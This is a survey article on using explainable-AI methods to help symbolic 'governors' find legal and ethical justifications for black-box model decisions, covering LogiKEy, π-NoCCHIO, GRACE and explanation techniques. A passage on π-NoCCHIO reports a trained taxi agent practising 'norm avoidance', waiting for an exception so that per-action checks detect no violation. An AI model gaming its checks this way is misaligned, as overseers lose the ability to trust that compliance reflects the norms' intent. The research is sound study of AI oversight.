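# Using explainable-AI methods to guide symbolic justification of black-box decisions

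## The proposal to link explanations with symbolic governors

Explainable AI is a set of techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A symbolic governor is a separate, logic-based program that checks a model's decisions against written rules and can approve, block or justify them. In 2020 the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld, both at the Freie Universität Berlin, proposed connecting the two. They expected that a program would find reasons to support a decision more easily if it had information about what triggered the decision.

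### Models, explanations and norms

A black-box model is a model whose route from input to decision people cannot read off. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) applies the term both when the observer does not know the model's internals and when the observer knows them but cannot interpret them. Neural networks often fit the second description, since anyone with the file can print every number in the network without finding a reason for its decision. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, described networks as "giving oracular pronouncements, but offering no explanation". This is a serious defect in law because a legal decision has to come with grounds, whereas speech recognition only has to be correct.

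Explanation methods try to connect a decision to the model's input features, which are individual inputs such as a claimant's age, a pixel or a word. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after the decision, often by observing how the model behaves on similar inputs. One common form is feature attribution, which scores each feature for its share in one decision. Another is the sufficient set, a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. An explanation can be wrong about the model, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model does.

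A norm is a rule stating what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and under what conditions. Many norms are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless an exception applies. A justification here is a derivation from norms and facts showing that a decision is permitted or required. An explanation can be good without being a justification. For example, "The model refused the loan because of the postcode" may explain the refusal well, but it doesn't show that any norm permits or requires it.

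Symbolic governors work with justifications. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019), which presents the LogiKEy framework for building such governors, describes a typical arrangement. The AI system suggests an action but does not yet carry it out. An "ethical reasoner" receives the suggestion, the encoded norms, and some hints about which data and background knowledge are relevant. It returns a verdict on whether the action is acceptable, with an explanation of the verdict. The system acts only if the action is judged acceptable.

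Researchers are still building governors of this general kind. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes one that surrounds an AI agent. A logic-based module derives which types of action are permitted, the agent picks the most useful action among those, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permitted. The paper's example is an AI therapist with a rule to protect private data. When a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, that rule alone stops the system from passing on the patient's location. After an outside adviser corrects it, the system adds a stronger rule about reporting foreseeable harm, which overrides the privacy rule. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, and for language models. Unlike Benzmüller and Lomfeld's proposal,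 which starts with a choice already made, GRACE works out the permissions before the agent chooses, so its logic module never has to find reasons for a finished choice.

### The 2020 proposal

Benzmüller and Lomfeld's (2020) short research manifesto, *Reasonable Machines*, calls for "ethico-legal governors" that wrap around a black-box model and interact with it. After the model decides, the governor searches formally encoded norms, set by regulating bodies, for reasons that would support the decision. The manifesto uses an analogy from psychology, in which the model supplies something like a fast intuition and the governor adds the slow reasoning that people often do only after they have made up their minds. On this view, reasons found after the fact can be good enough for accountability as long as they meet the moral or legal standards in force.

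A governor may reconstruct the model's decision or defend it with reasons that are not the model's own. The German version of the manifesto, in a 2020 collection from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences (BBAW), gives the example of a self-driving car that does not swerve to avoid a pedestrian. One could defend this decision by citing the owner's interest in the passengers' survival, or the danger that an abrupt swerve poses to uninvolved people nearby. A governor given only the decision has no particular reason to try one of these justifications before the other.

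Benzmüller and Lomfeld divide the work into seven modules, which range from the overall architecture to use cases and empirical studies. Module 3 covers the symbolic reasoning tools that do the searching. Module 4, on interpretable AI, includes the idea of training a second neural network to produce reasons. The rest of module 4 concerns explainable-AI techniques, which "have to be assessed and, if possible, integrated" with the tools of module 3 to guide their search.

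The proposal rests on a single-sentence claim that the more one can learn about the "particular information bits that trigger the decisions" of a model, "the easier the corresponding reasoning tasks, i.e. the search for justifications, should become".

Benzmüller and Lomfeld expect explanations to make justification easier, but they do not define "easier", which could mean less computing time, fewer steps of inference, or fewer norms to try before one fits. They do not claim that an explanation makes the resulting justification better, or that a justification will exist. They give no algorithm for passing an explanation to a reasoner and report no experiment. For explanation techniques, they cite one survey, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, and leave open which to use.

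The expectation is still plausible. In a later chapter, *Symbolische Kontrolle für subsymbolische Künstliche Intelligenz?*, Benzmüller (2025) lists poor performance in searching large bodies of data or large solution spaces among the persistent weaknesses of symbolic AI. A governor working over a real legal code would face this weakness, so some indication of where to start would help. The reasoner in the 2019 architecture already accepts hints about relevant data, and the output of an explanation method could serve as one.

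The idea may have stayed a sketch partly for lack of funding. In the same chapter, Benzmüller reports that, from the end of the 2010s, attempts to win German research funding for hybrid and safe AI failed. He still argues for what he now calls symbolic protective shells.

### Why explanation alone does not settle trust and control

Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to use explanations but have little confidence in them as a route to trust, mainly because understanding a fault does not remove it. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that flip the output, and they absorb biases from their training data. Benzmüller and Lomfeld point out that interpreting a model does not easily get rid of either problem. Someone then has to take the system offline, trace the fault and repair it, which they describe as a challenging engineering process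 of many steps. The process is even harder if the model goes on learning while in use. They consider the governor complementary to this work and, as an additional measure, more promising.

Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2021), in *Value-Oriented Ethico-Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, also object that explanations come after the fact, so they are hardly suited to preventing a disaster and could even invite attacks. In his 2025 chapter, Benzmüller returns to the worry about manipulation and argues that in some critical settings it is better not to disclose how the inner system works. He also holds that current explainable AI only partly addresses the ethical and legal problems that opacity creates. In his view, safety depends much more on the shell working correctly, ideally with a proof that it does, than on how the system inside arrives at its preferred action.

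Only some of these objections apply to the combined proposal. A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision but can still come before the action. If the governor holds the action back until it has found a justification, an explanation computed in the meantime arrives early enough, though computing it lengthens the wait, which is a real drawback for a car approaching a pedestrian. Attackers are less of a concern if only the governor receives the explanation. The objection about repair still applies, because accurately reporting that a model relies on a biased pattern does not remove the bias. This is presumably why the manifesto uses explanation only to aid the search for a justification and relies on the governor for trust and control.

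### A fictional welfare benefit

A welfare benefit that Bench-Capon invented in 1993 helps show what the proposal would involve. The benefit covers pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Bench-Capon chose an artificial problem so that the correct rule would be known in advance and a program could generate as many cases as needed. A network's reasoning can then be checked against the rule, which is not possible in a real field of law that nobody fully understands.

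Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, restate the rule in logic. A person x is eligible exactly when six conditions all hold:

Eligible(x) ⇔ C1(x) ∧ C2(x) ∧ C3(x) ∧ C4(x) ∧ C5(x) ∧ C6(x)

The same researchers supply a claimant, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, who meets every one of them.

| Condition | What the rule requires | The claimant |
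|---|---|---|
| C1: age and gender | a woman of at least 60, or a man of at least 65 | a woman of 84 |
| C2: contributions | at least four of the last five contributions paid | four paid, the first missing |
| C3: relationship | spouse of the patient | spouse |
| C4: residence | not absent from the UK | not absent |
| C5: resources | capital resources below £3,000 | £1,569 |
| C6: patient type and distance | under 50 miles from the hospital for an in-patient, 50 miles or more for an out-patient | out-patient, 74 miles |

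Even a rule this simple changes slightly when it is translated into logic. In Bench-Capon's wording, the claimant's capital must not exceed 3,000, which allows a capital of exactly 3,000, but the formula does not allow it.

The six conditions use twelve input features: age, gender, the five contributions, spouse, absence, resources, patient type and distance. Each case also contains 52 noise features, which are numbers from 0 to 100 that don't affect eligibility. A model therefore receives 64 features, with no indication in the data of which twelve are relevant.

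Bench-Capon picked the conditions to represent typical kinds of legal requirement. Being a spouse and not being absent are yes-or-no conditions. The resources condition sets a threshold. The contributions condition involves five features but doesn't require all of them. The two remaining conditions are awkward because the importance of one feature depends on the value of another. Gender matters only from age 60 up to 65. Distance can count for or against a claimant. Living 74 miles away helps this woman's claim because her husband is an out-patient, but it would defeat the claim if he were an in-patient.

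Two of the twelve relevant features do not affect this claimant's eligibility. At 84 she is past both pension ages, so her gender does not matter, and neither does the missing first contribution, because she has paid the other four. The remaining ten values guarantee her eligibility under the rule, whatever the other 54 features are.

In this case, a governor would hold the six conditions and a norm, added here for the example, that the benefits office must pay anyone who is eligible. It would express the facts through predicates, which are terms that are true or false of a case, such as "is the patient's spouse". After a network approves the claim from the 64 numbers, the governor would have to derive the duty to pay. A list of the features that influenced the network's decision might help it choose which facts to consider first. The help would hardly be noticeable with six conditions, but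 it could matter a good deal with thousands of provisions, many of them defeasible.

### Three things that can go wrong separately

Suppose the network has approved the claim, an explanation method has scored the features, and the governor has used the scores and found a derivation. This would still leave three questions open about whether the proposal has succeeded, and a good answer to one would not guarantee good answers to the others.

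Bench-Capon's networks classified about 99 per cent of test cases correctly while largely disregarding two of the six conditions. A network's rationale, the rule it in effect applies, may therefore not be the rule it was meant to learn. An explanation that named exactly the twelve relevant features would look right to anyone who knows the benefit, but it might still describe the network incorrectly.

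A faithful explanation does not necessarily speed up the governor's search. If the network had relied on one of the noise features, a faithful explanation would direct the governor to a feature that appears in no norm, which would not help it find a derivation. An unfaithful explanation that happened to list the features in the rule would lead it straight to the derivation, so anyone who measured only the time saved would prefer the unfaithful explanation.

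If the facts are correct, the derivation justifies the decision by proving that the claimant is entitled to her money, whatever happened inside the network. Benzmüller and Lomfeld can reasonably say that this is what a claimant or a court needs. However, the derivation justifies only that one payment and gives no assurance about the network that proposed it. If the next claimant lives 74 miles from a spouse who is an in-patient, a network that disregards distance will approve that claim too. The governor would find no derivation and could block the payment, as long as the facts it received were true.

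## How a symbolic governor searches for a justification

To justify the payment to the 84-year-old claimant, the governor has to assemble a derivation. Its inputs are norms written in logic, facts about the case, and the decision to test. When the search succeeds, the governor returns the norms and facts that together show the decision to be permitted or required. When it fails, the most helpful output is a counter-model, which describes a possible situation where every norm and fact holds but the decision is still not permitted. Someone who reads the counter-model can often see which fact is missing. The governor may also run out of time and return nothing useful.

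### Duties, permissions and exceptions

Deontic logic is the branch of logic concerned with duties. It writes O p for "p is obligatory", P p for "p is permitted" and F p for "p is forbidden". The standard version defines permission and prohibition in terms of obligation:

F p = O ¬p

P p = ¬O ¬p

An action is forbidden if there is a duty not to perform it, and permitted if there is no such duty. The axiom ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p) rules out contradictory duties. Any obligatory action is therefore also permitted, so a governor that derives a duty to pay the claimant has also shown that paying her is permitted.

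A bare permission is harder to derive, since legal codes seldom list everything they allow. If the norms do not cover an action, neither "forbidden" nor "permitted" follows from them, and the designers must decide whether to treat it as permitted. If they do, the governor searches for a prohibition and approves the action when it finds none. This is a reasonable safety check, but it gives a claimant or a court little explanation. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want the governor to produce reasons, which requires a norm that supports the decision.

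Most norms carry a condition. The notation O(p/q) means that p is obligatory given q, so the duty of the benefits office becomes O(pay(x)/Eligible(x)). Many norms also have exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, writes a duty p with an exception q as

(not q) → O p

Here "not q" holds whenever the system cannot derive q from its knowledge base. This is weaker than establishing that q is false, because the system treats any unrecorded exception as absent.

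Two norms can also apply to the same case and require incompatible actions. Designers can write an exception into one of them, rank the norms so that the stronger overrides the weaker, or rank the people and bodies that issued them. Logicians disagree about whether failing to follow the losing norm still counts as a violation. On one reading, a person who uses an exception still violates the original duty, but the circumstances excuse it. On another, which Alcaraz attributes to Sergot and Prakken, there is no violation. A governor that logs violations would record the same decision differently under the two readings.

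### Searching for the claimant's justification

The governor can work backwards from the decision. It searches for norms that conclude in a duty or permission to pay and finds the one that applies to eligible people. It then searches for whatever establishes eligibility and finds the rule with the six conditions. Those conditions mention twelve of the 64 input features, which become the candidates. The governor never considers the 52 noise features because no norm mentions them, so it doesn't need an explanation of the network to ignore them.

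The governor next tests for entailment, meaning that the decision must be permitted if the chosen norms and facts all hold. The twelve facts satisfy all six conditions, so the claimant is eligible and the duty to pay follows. The governor then checks whether any other norm defeats this conclusion, and none does in Bench-Capon's small scheme.

The last step is to remove anything superfluous. A justification is minimal if it establishes the decision and no smaller part of it would do so. The simplest method removes one item at a time and checks whether the duty to pay still follows. If it does, the item stays out, and otherwise it goes back in.

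| Fact removed | Does the duty to pay still follow? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes, at 84 she is past both pension ages | Leave out |
| Missing first contribution | Yes, the four paid ones are enough | Leave out |
| Any one of the four paid contributions | No, only three would remain | Keep |
| Age | No, nothing else shows that she has reached pension age | Keep |
| Patient type | No, 74 miles would defeat the claim for an in-patient | Keep |
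| Distance | No, an out-patient's spouse must live at least 50 miles away | Keep |
| Spouse, residence, resources | No, each is a condition in its own right | Keep |

After twelve tests, the governor has ten facts, the eligibility rule, and the payment norm. Dropping gender relies on the background knowledge that the scheme classes every claimant as a man or a woman.

A decision can have more than one minimal justification. If the claimant had paid all five contributions, there would be five minimal justifications, each omitting a different contribution, and the order of removal would determine which one the governor reported. A single pass guarantees that nothing in the result is superfluous, but it may not find the shortest justification.

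### An invented exception

Suppose the scheme had one more norm, invented here for illustration, under which nobody receives the benefit if the hospital already pays for their travel. The encoding now has two parts:

Eligible(x) ∧ not HospitalPays(x) → O pay(x)

HospitalPays(x) → F pay(x)

As long as the governor has no information about who pays the fares, the duty to pay the claimant holds. Once a clerk adds the fact that the hospital reimburses her, the duty no longer follows and the payment is forbidden, even though all ten facts are still true and she still meets all six conditions. In reasoning with exceptions, an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which can never happen in ordinary logic.

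This makes pruning dangerous. If the governor removed the new fact as it removed gender, the duty to pay would reappear, and the output would look like a minimal justification for a payment that the norms forbid. The governor must therefore check for exceptions against all the known facts, and may prune only the facts that support the conclusion.

The governor also needs its own access to the case file to find the new fact, because none of the network's 64 features records who pays for travel. Even a faithful explanation of the network's decision could not include that fact. The governor's designers must also decide what to do when the file has no record of who pays. They could let the payment go ahead, as the encoding above does, or require proof that the hospital does not pay. Requiring proof would add an eleventh fact to the justification and delay every claim whose file lacks that proof.

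### What makes the search costly

Twelve candidate facts have 4,096 possible subsets, and 64 have about 18 billion billion. The governor can avoid checking them all by removing facts one at a time, but it must first find a set that justifies the decision. In a large legal code, several norms may support the same decision, each with conditions that depend on further definitions, and the governor may follow many of these chains without finding a justification. Exceptions multiply the work because each can have its own exceptions. Showing that no justification exists often takes the most work, because the governor must rule out every route to one.

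The choice of logic also affects whether the search is guaranteed to finish. If the norms contain only simple true-or-false statements, a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows, though it may take very long. If the norms can generalize without restriction over persons, objects or properties, no program can settle every such question. When a prover then reaches its time limit without finding a proof, the result doesn't show whether no proof exists or the prover only needed more time.

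### LogiKEy and the use of general-purpose provers

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and Lomfeld suggest adapting for the search, carries this risk in exchange for flexibility. There are many competing deontic logics, or logics of duty, and writing a dedicated prover for each would be slow. Benzmüller and colleagues instead translate them into higher-order logic, an expressive language that can make general statements about properties as well as individuals. Good provers for it already exist, and LogiKEy benefits whenever their developers improve them.

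The translation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, ordered by how good they are. For a deontic logic known as system E, the statement O(ψ/φ) becomes

∀w [(φ(w) ∧ ∀y (φ(y) → w R y)) → ψ(w)]

where w R y means that world w is at least as good as world y. In words, ψ holds in all the best worlds among those where φ holds. The whole encoding takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that the translation is faithful, so that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

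System E allows exceptions without making the norms contradict each other. In the best worlds where the claimant is eligible, she may always get her money, while in the best worlds where she is eligible and the hospital pays, she does not. The drawback is that a duty given eligibility does not automatically carry over to eligibility plus some irrelevant fact, such as the colour of her front door. Isabelle/HOL confirmed that it does carry over if the ordering of worlds is transitive and the added fact holds in at least one of the best worlds. A governor built on system E would need such assumptions to derive much about a real case file.

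Two tools in Isabelle/HOL do the searching. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to a range of automatic provers and, if one succeeds, reports which premises the proof used. Nitpick looks for a counter-model. A governor could run both on the claim that a payment is obligatory, and a proof or a counter-model would settle whether the claim follows. However, Nitpick explores only finite models, and it stopped giving answers when a student encoded a logic of action and time that requires infinite ones.

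Benzmüller and colleagues tested the approach on a small problem from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it processes unlawfully. A separate agreement obliges the company to keep data it has processed lawfully. In the test case, the company has processed a man's data unlawfully. Standard deontic logic produces a contradiction here, although lawyers would see nothing paradoxical. The duty to process data lawfully and the duty to keep lawfully processed data together imply a duty to keep the man's data, while the violation implies a duty to erase them.

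A prover found the contradiction within a few milliseconds. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the provers could also derive that it is obligatory to kill Mary, who has no part in the story. A governor with this encoding could quickly justify any decision. It therefore has to check that its norms and facts are consistent before looking for support for a decision.

The premises that Sledgehammer listed give a clue to what went wrong. The proof that the company must erase the data used four of the six encoded premises, and those four form a sensible argument. The proof of a duty to kill Mary used all six. When the same norms were written in system E, Nitpick found a model that satisfies all the premises, and a counter-model to the duty to kill Mary. The provers searched again for a contradiction and timed out. Nitpick's model established that the premises were consistent, which the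 time-out could not have done.

A time of a few milliseconds is encouraging, but the test involved only six premises about one item of data. Benzmüller and colleagues call such experiments a first assessment and want larger benchmarks. They have also encoded a much more demanding ethical argument, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's derivation of a right to freedom and well-being. People laid out the main steps of that proof, and the provers filled in the details. A governor approving payments on its own could not count on people to supply the main steps.

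### When the norms depend on values

Legal rules often run out or collide, and judges then weigh the values behind them. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, encoded a theory of this weighing that Lomfeld had developed. It has four basic values, freedom, security, utility and equality, which divide into eight more specific principles. A legal rule becomes a preference between values that holds under certain conditions:

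(E₁ ∧ E₂) ⇒ A outranks B

For instance, if there is a pandemic (E₁) and a voluntary shutdown has failed (E₂), health security (A) outranks freedom of movement (B). The theory uses no numerical weights.

One of their test cases is *Pierson v. Post*, an American dispute from 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court ruled for Pierson. In the encoding, taking a wild animal triggers a rule that ranks stability, here the certainty that comes with visible possession, above a person's will to possess. Sledgehammer found a proof from this rule and the facts that Pierson should win.

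The researchers then wrote out the case Post might have made. In this version, a fox closely pursued by a skilled hunter is no longer roaming free, and because foxes damage farms, efficiency together with the hunter's will outranks stability. From these premises, Sledgehammer proved that Post should win. Nitpick confirmed that each set of premises was consistent. The researchers describe both tools as very responsive.

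A governor with access to both sets of premises could probably have defended either outcome. The provers show that a ruling follows from a ranking of values, but somebody else has to choose the ranking. This is presumably one reason Benzmüller and Lomfeld want regulating bodies to define the norms. The encoding is also limited because it expresses rules with the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which does not allow exceptions. Benzmüller and colleagues consider this sufficient for illustration but say that realistic cases need conditionals that allow exceptions.

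### π-NoCCHIO: advisers who argue over the norms

Alcaraz's thesis, supervised by LogiKEy co-author Leendert van der Torre, replaces general theorem proving with a procedure that needs less computation. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, trains a reinforcement learning agent and uses a component called the judge to check after each action whether the agent has violated a norm. The judge builds on Jiminy, an earlier design by Liao and colleagues that represents each interested party by an avatar, a software model of that party's views. In their smart-home example, the parties are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Jiminy first compares the avatars' arguments. If a dilemma remains, it pools their norms, and if that doesn't resolve it, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence.

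In π-NoCCHIO, the avatars argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Each avatar contributes arguments and states which other arguments these attack. The judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments they attack, and repeats the process with those that remain. A norm is in force if it is among the accepted arguments at the end.

Alcaraz's running example is a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi, and taxis need to let passengers in and out. The law enforcement avatar attacks that argument because there is a parking space nearby. No argument attacks the one about parking, so the taxi exception fails and the prohibition applies again. The taxi has stopped, so the judge records a violation.

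The agent keeps separate estimates of future reward and future norm violations. When choosing an action, it considers only those with the fewest expected violations and takes the one with the highest expected reward. In the example, stopping at once would earn 100 points and driving on at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each breaks a norm. The taxi therefore drives to the parking space at 50 km/h, within the speed limit, and earns 60 points.

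Alcaraz tested the system in a simulated town of ten by ten squares, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In the basic version, the trained agent scored 77 points without a violation, close to the violation-free maximum of 79. In a version with no time penalty until the taxi picked up a passenger, it reached the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation. A third version randomly cancelled the exception to the speed limit, to imitate a person stepping in, and the agent adapted. Another variant of the agent, which Alcaraz let tolerate one violation, took a short cut across the pavement.

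The agent achieved the maximum score because it had learned to wait for an evening exception to the speed limit before collecting its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A governor that checked each action separately would have detected no violation, since every action complied with the norms in force at the time.

Working out which arguments survive took only 6 milliseconds on average for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. But this step involves much less than a search for a proof, because the arguments and attacks are already in place. Writing them takes much of the effort, so the thesis also proposes a way to learn them from data.

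The judge takes its facts from the state of the environment, such as the vehicle's speed or the distance to the nearest car park, rather than from feature attributions. Simple rules can extract these facts, and Alcaraz suggests that a classifier or a language model could extract them from images or text. The deployed agent does not need the judge. After training, the operator can disconnect the avatars, and reconnect them after an accident to reconstruct which norms applied. This is much closer to a training method with an audit trail than to the governor of the 2020 proposal, which searches for reasons each time the model decides.

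### GRACE: permissions before the choice

GRACE, by contrast, keeps its governor running alongside the agent. Jahn and colleagues split each decision into three steps:

permitted types = MoralModule(observation)

proposed action = DecisionModule(permitted types, observation)

final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The moral module stores rules of the form "if this kind of fact holds, that is a reason for this type of action", along with priorities among the rules. For each observation, it fills in the rules that apply and removes any that conflict with a higher-priority rule. The decision module contains the original agent, which may be a neural network, and the guard checks each concrete action the agent proposes. When the AI therapist from the earlier example decides to report a risk of self-harm and dials a number, the guard can reject the call if the number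 does not belong to an emergency service. Deciding whether a concrete action belongs to a permitted type can be difficult.

An extended version of the therapist example shows what happens when the priorities don't settle a conflict. The patient now adds a request not to intervene, so three rules apply: protect the patient's location, follow the patient's wishes, and report foreseeable harm. Reporting outranks privacy because the outside adviser's correction gave the reporting rule priority over the rules that had applied in the criticised case. The patient had expressed no wish in that case, so the system has no ranking between reporting the danger and respecting the request. The moral module returns both as permitted and leaves the choice to the agent.

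A governor of the 2020 kind, given the same rules, would find a justification for whichever of the two the agent chose, though many people would think one of them badly wrong. In GRACE, the adviser remedies this with another correction, naming the action, what the system should have done instead, and the reason. The quality of the justifications therefore depends on the quality of the corrections so far. Jahn and colleagues are still developing a full implementation. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably the system follows its norms, and how well it takes advice from real overseers.

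GRACE does not take feature attributions as input either. Its moral module uses observations and the adviser's corrections, and the guard examines the proposed action. As in π-NoCCHIO, the norms apply to the situation and the agent's action in it, so neither system needs information about which inputs led the agent to its choice.

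## What the surveys offer and how to choose a technique

Building the governor from the 2020 proposal requires choosing an explanation technique, but for guidance Benzmüller and Lomfeld only cite a 2018 survey. Several later surveys cover the field, mostly on the assumption that a person will read the explanation. A program that searches norms has different requirements. It can easily process 64 scores, but it can't use a highlighted patch of an image until someone supplies a term for what the patch shows.

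### The 2018 survey and what followed

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* divides the field by the problem that a method solves:

- Model explanation produces an understandable model, often a decision tree, that imitates the black box on all inputs.
- Outcome explanation accounts for one decision, such as the approval of the 84-year-old's claim.
- Inspection produces a plot or other display of the black box's behaviour, for instance how its approvals vary with age.
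- Transparent design does without the black box and trains an understandable model from the start.

A governor justifies one decision at a time, so it mainly needs outcome explanation. In 2018 this part of the field had the fewest methods. The survey's main table lists 54 methods, of which 22 explain whole models and seven explain single outcomes. Five of those seven explain deep neural networks by highlighting image regions or words. The other two, LIME and MES, work with any model. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case and reports the weights as scores, while MES returns rules.

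The survey also sorts methods by type of model, data and output. Its eight output types include trees, rules and feature scores. They omit sufficient sets, and also counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change for the decision to change. Sufficient sets are the output closest to logic and the technique that suits a prover best, but a reader who followed Benzmüller and Lomfeld's reference to the survey would probably have missed them. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists papers on sufficient sets from 2018 onwards, under names such as "prime implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons".

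For lack of material, Guidotti and colleagues do not address whether the investigator may query the black box at will or whether the investigator knows all the features it uses. The answers to these practical questions determine which techniques the builder of a governor can use.

Three years later, an overlapping group of researchers rewrote the classification in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). They sorted methods by the explanation each returns and the data it works on, and gave counterfactuals their own category. They also ran four methods on two public datasets, one about incomes and one about credit. LIME and SHAP return scores, and SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide responsibility for a prediction among the features. ANCHOR and LORE return rules, and LORE also returns counterfactual rules.

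LORE and LIME imitated the black boxes well, with fidelity scores of at least 0.96 out of 1 in every reported test. ANCHOR scored 0.98 or more on the income data but only 0.62 to 0.80 on the credit data. SHAP's scores were mostly lower, but SHAP does not build an imitation of the model, so the researchers had to train a classifier on its output to measure fidelity. SHAP and LIME usually took well under a second per explanation, while the rule methods took between 2 and 50 seconds.

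None of the four was especially stable, so similar cases could get quite different explanations. LORE did worst on the credit data, though part of the gap may be because it is hard to measure how far apart two rules are. In a governor, instability could lead to different searches for two nearly identical claimants, who would then receive different justifications, even if both were valid.

### Explanations that a program has to read

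Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker, which rules out a prover as the recipient. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) has a broader definition, in which the recipient is often a person but need not be, since software agents can exchange explanations with each other. The paper reviews more than 50 surveys and merges their terms into one classification, organised around the problem, the explanation method and the measures of quality.

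Their classification also includes the property that someone building a governor would look for first. They call it satisfiability, and a method has it if its output "readily" allows the use of formal tools such as solvers. They describe it in one sentence and give no example. They also leave it out of the seven criteria by which they sort their example methods at the end, so a reader cannot use that table to find which methods have it.

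Schwalbe and Finzel are more helpful on the language of rules. The simplest rules only join conditions with "and", others use full Boolean logic, and the most expressive use first-order logic, which can describe relations between individuals. The rule for the benefit needs first-order logic because the claimant must be the spouse of the particular person in hospital. One of their examples, LIME-Aleph, learns first-order rules for a single decision from similar cases and symbolic background knowledge. They also point to an older literature on extracting rules from whole neural networks, whose methods reached their limits on large modern networks.

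Argumentation is another possible link. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys explanations built from arguments and the attacks between them, both for models that use argumentation themselves and for black boxes explained afterwards. The judge in π-NoCCHIO already evaluates structures of this kind, so an explanation in the form of arguments would need less conversion than a list of scores. But the explanation's arguments are about why the model made its decision, while the judge's are about whether a norm applies, so someone would still have to connect the two. Neither this work nor the satisfiability criterion is a method for guiding a search for justifications.

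### What each type of output is good for

The table sets out six types of output with a symbolic reasoner as the recipient.

| Output | What a reasoner can do with it | Access to the model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Try the facts behind high-scoring features first | Queries for some methods, internals for others | With some methods, the scores add up to the gap between this prediction and a reference; the top features may still not suffice for the decision |
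| Sufficient sets | Use "these values lead to this decision" as a true statement about the model | The full model for a proof, queries for an estimate | If proved, every input with these values gets the same decision |
| Counterfactuals | Compare two cases and look for a norm that separates them | Queries for some methods, internals for others | One query confirms that the decision changes; only formal methods prove that no smaller change would do |
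| Rules | Load them as conditionals, once each feature has a matching predicate | Queries for many methods, internals for some | Usually only measured agreement with the model on sampled cases |
| Concepts | Match them to predicates such as "pedestrian" | Internal activations, usually with labelled examples | None that the concept means what its label suggests |
| Text | Nothing until someone translates it into logic | Often a model trained to produce it | None |

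Sufficient sets give the strongest guarantee but also have the strictest requirements. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual approach for models made of many decision trees, which is to write the case, the model and the prediction as logical formulas. This requires the complete model. It also guarantees only the predicted class, so a set that guarantees approval may still let the network's confidence vary.

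Computing time is the other drawback. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations are hard to compute for random forests and neural networks, whereas *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports fast exact procedures for single decision trees and rule lists. The method in *FAME* (2026) analyzes a conservative simplification of a neural network. The resulting set of features is still sufficient, but it may contain some that an exact proof would have dropped.

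Sampling avoids the computation that a proof requires, but it can't guarantee that an explanation is sufficient. ANCHOR, for example, tests a candidate rule on altered copies of the case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared ANCHOR and a similar method with verified explanations and found that at most 25 per cent of the sampled sets were sufficient. A governor should therefore treat a sampled set only as a hint about where to look and never enter it as a premise.

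Concepts look attractive because legal norms are written in terms of concepts rather than pixels. They are most useful for images, where the inputs have no legal meaning, and less useful for the welfare data, where the columns already have names like "age" and "distance".

### Five choices behind a set of scores

Scores are the easiest output to obtain and to misread. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) draws on 105 works and argues that every scoring method relies on assumptions. It traces the differences between methods to five choices, though no single method involves all five.

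| Choice | Question it settles | In the claimant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | If the method hides her age, does it substitute any claimant's age or one that fits her other data? |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Is the comparison an average claimant or one who narrowly fails? |
| Path | By what route does the method move from the reference to the case? | Do all 64 values change together, or some before others? |
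| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases count as nearby? | How different from her may the altered claimants be? |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | How does it divide the approval score among the neurons at each layer? |

The choice of reference alone can mislead a governor. Suppose the method compares the claimant with a single reference claimant who is also married to the patient. Marriage scores zero because the two cases do not differ in it, even though only a spouse can receive the benefit. A governor that tried facts in order of score would leave this essential fact until last. The same feature could score highly if the method used a range of reference claimants, some of them not married to the patient. Both scores would be correct, because each measures the feature's effect relative to a different reference.

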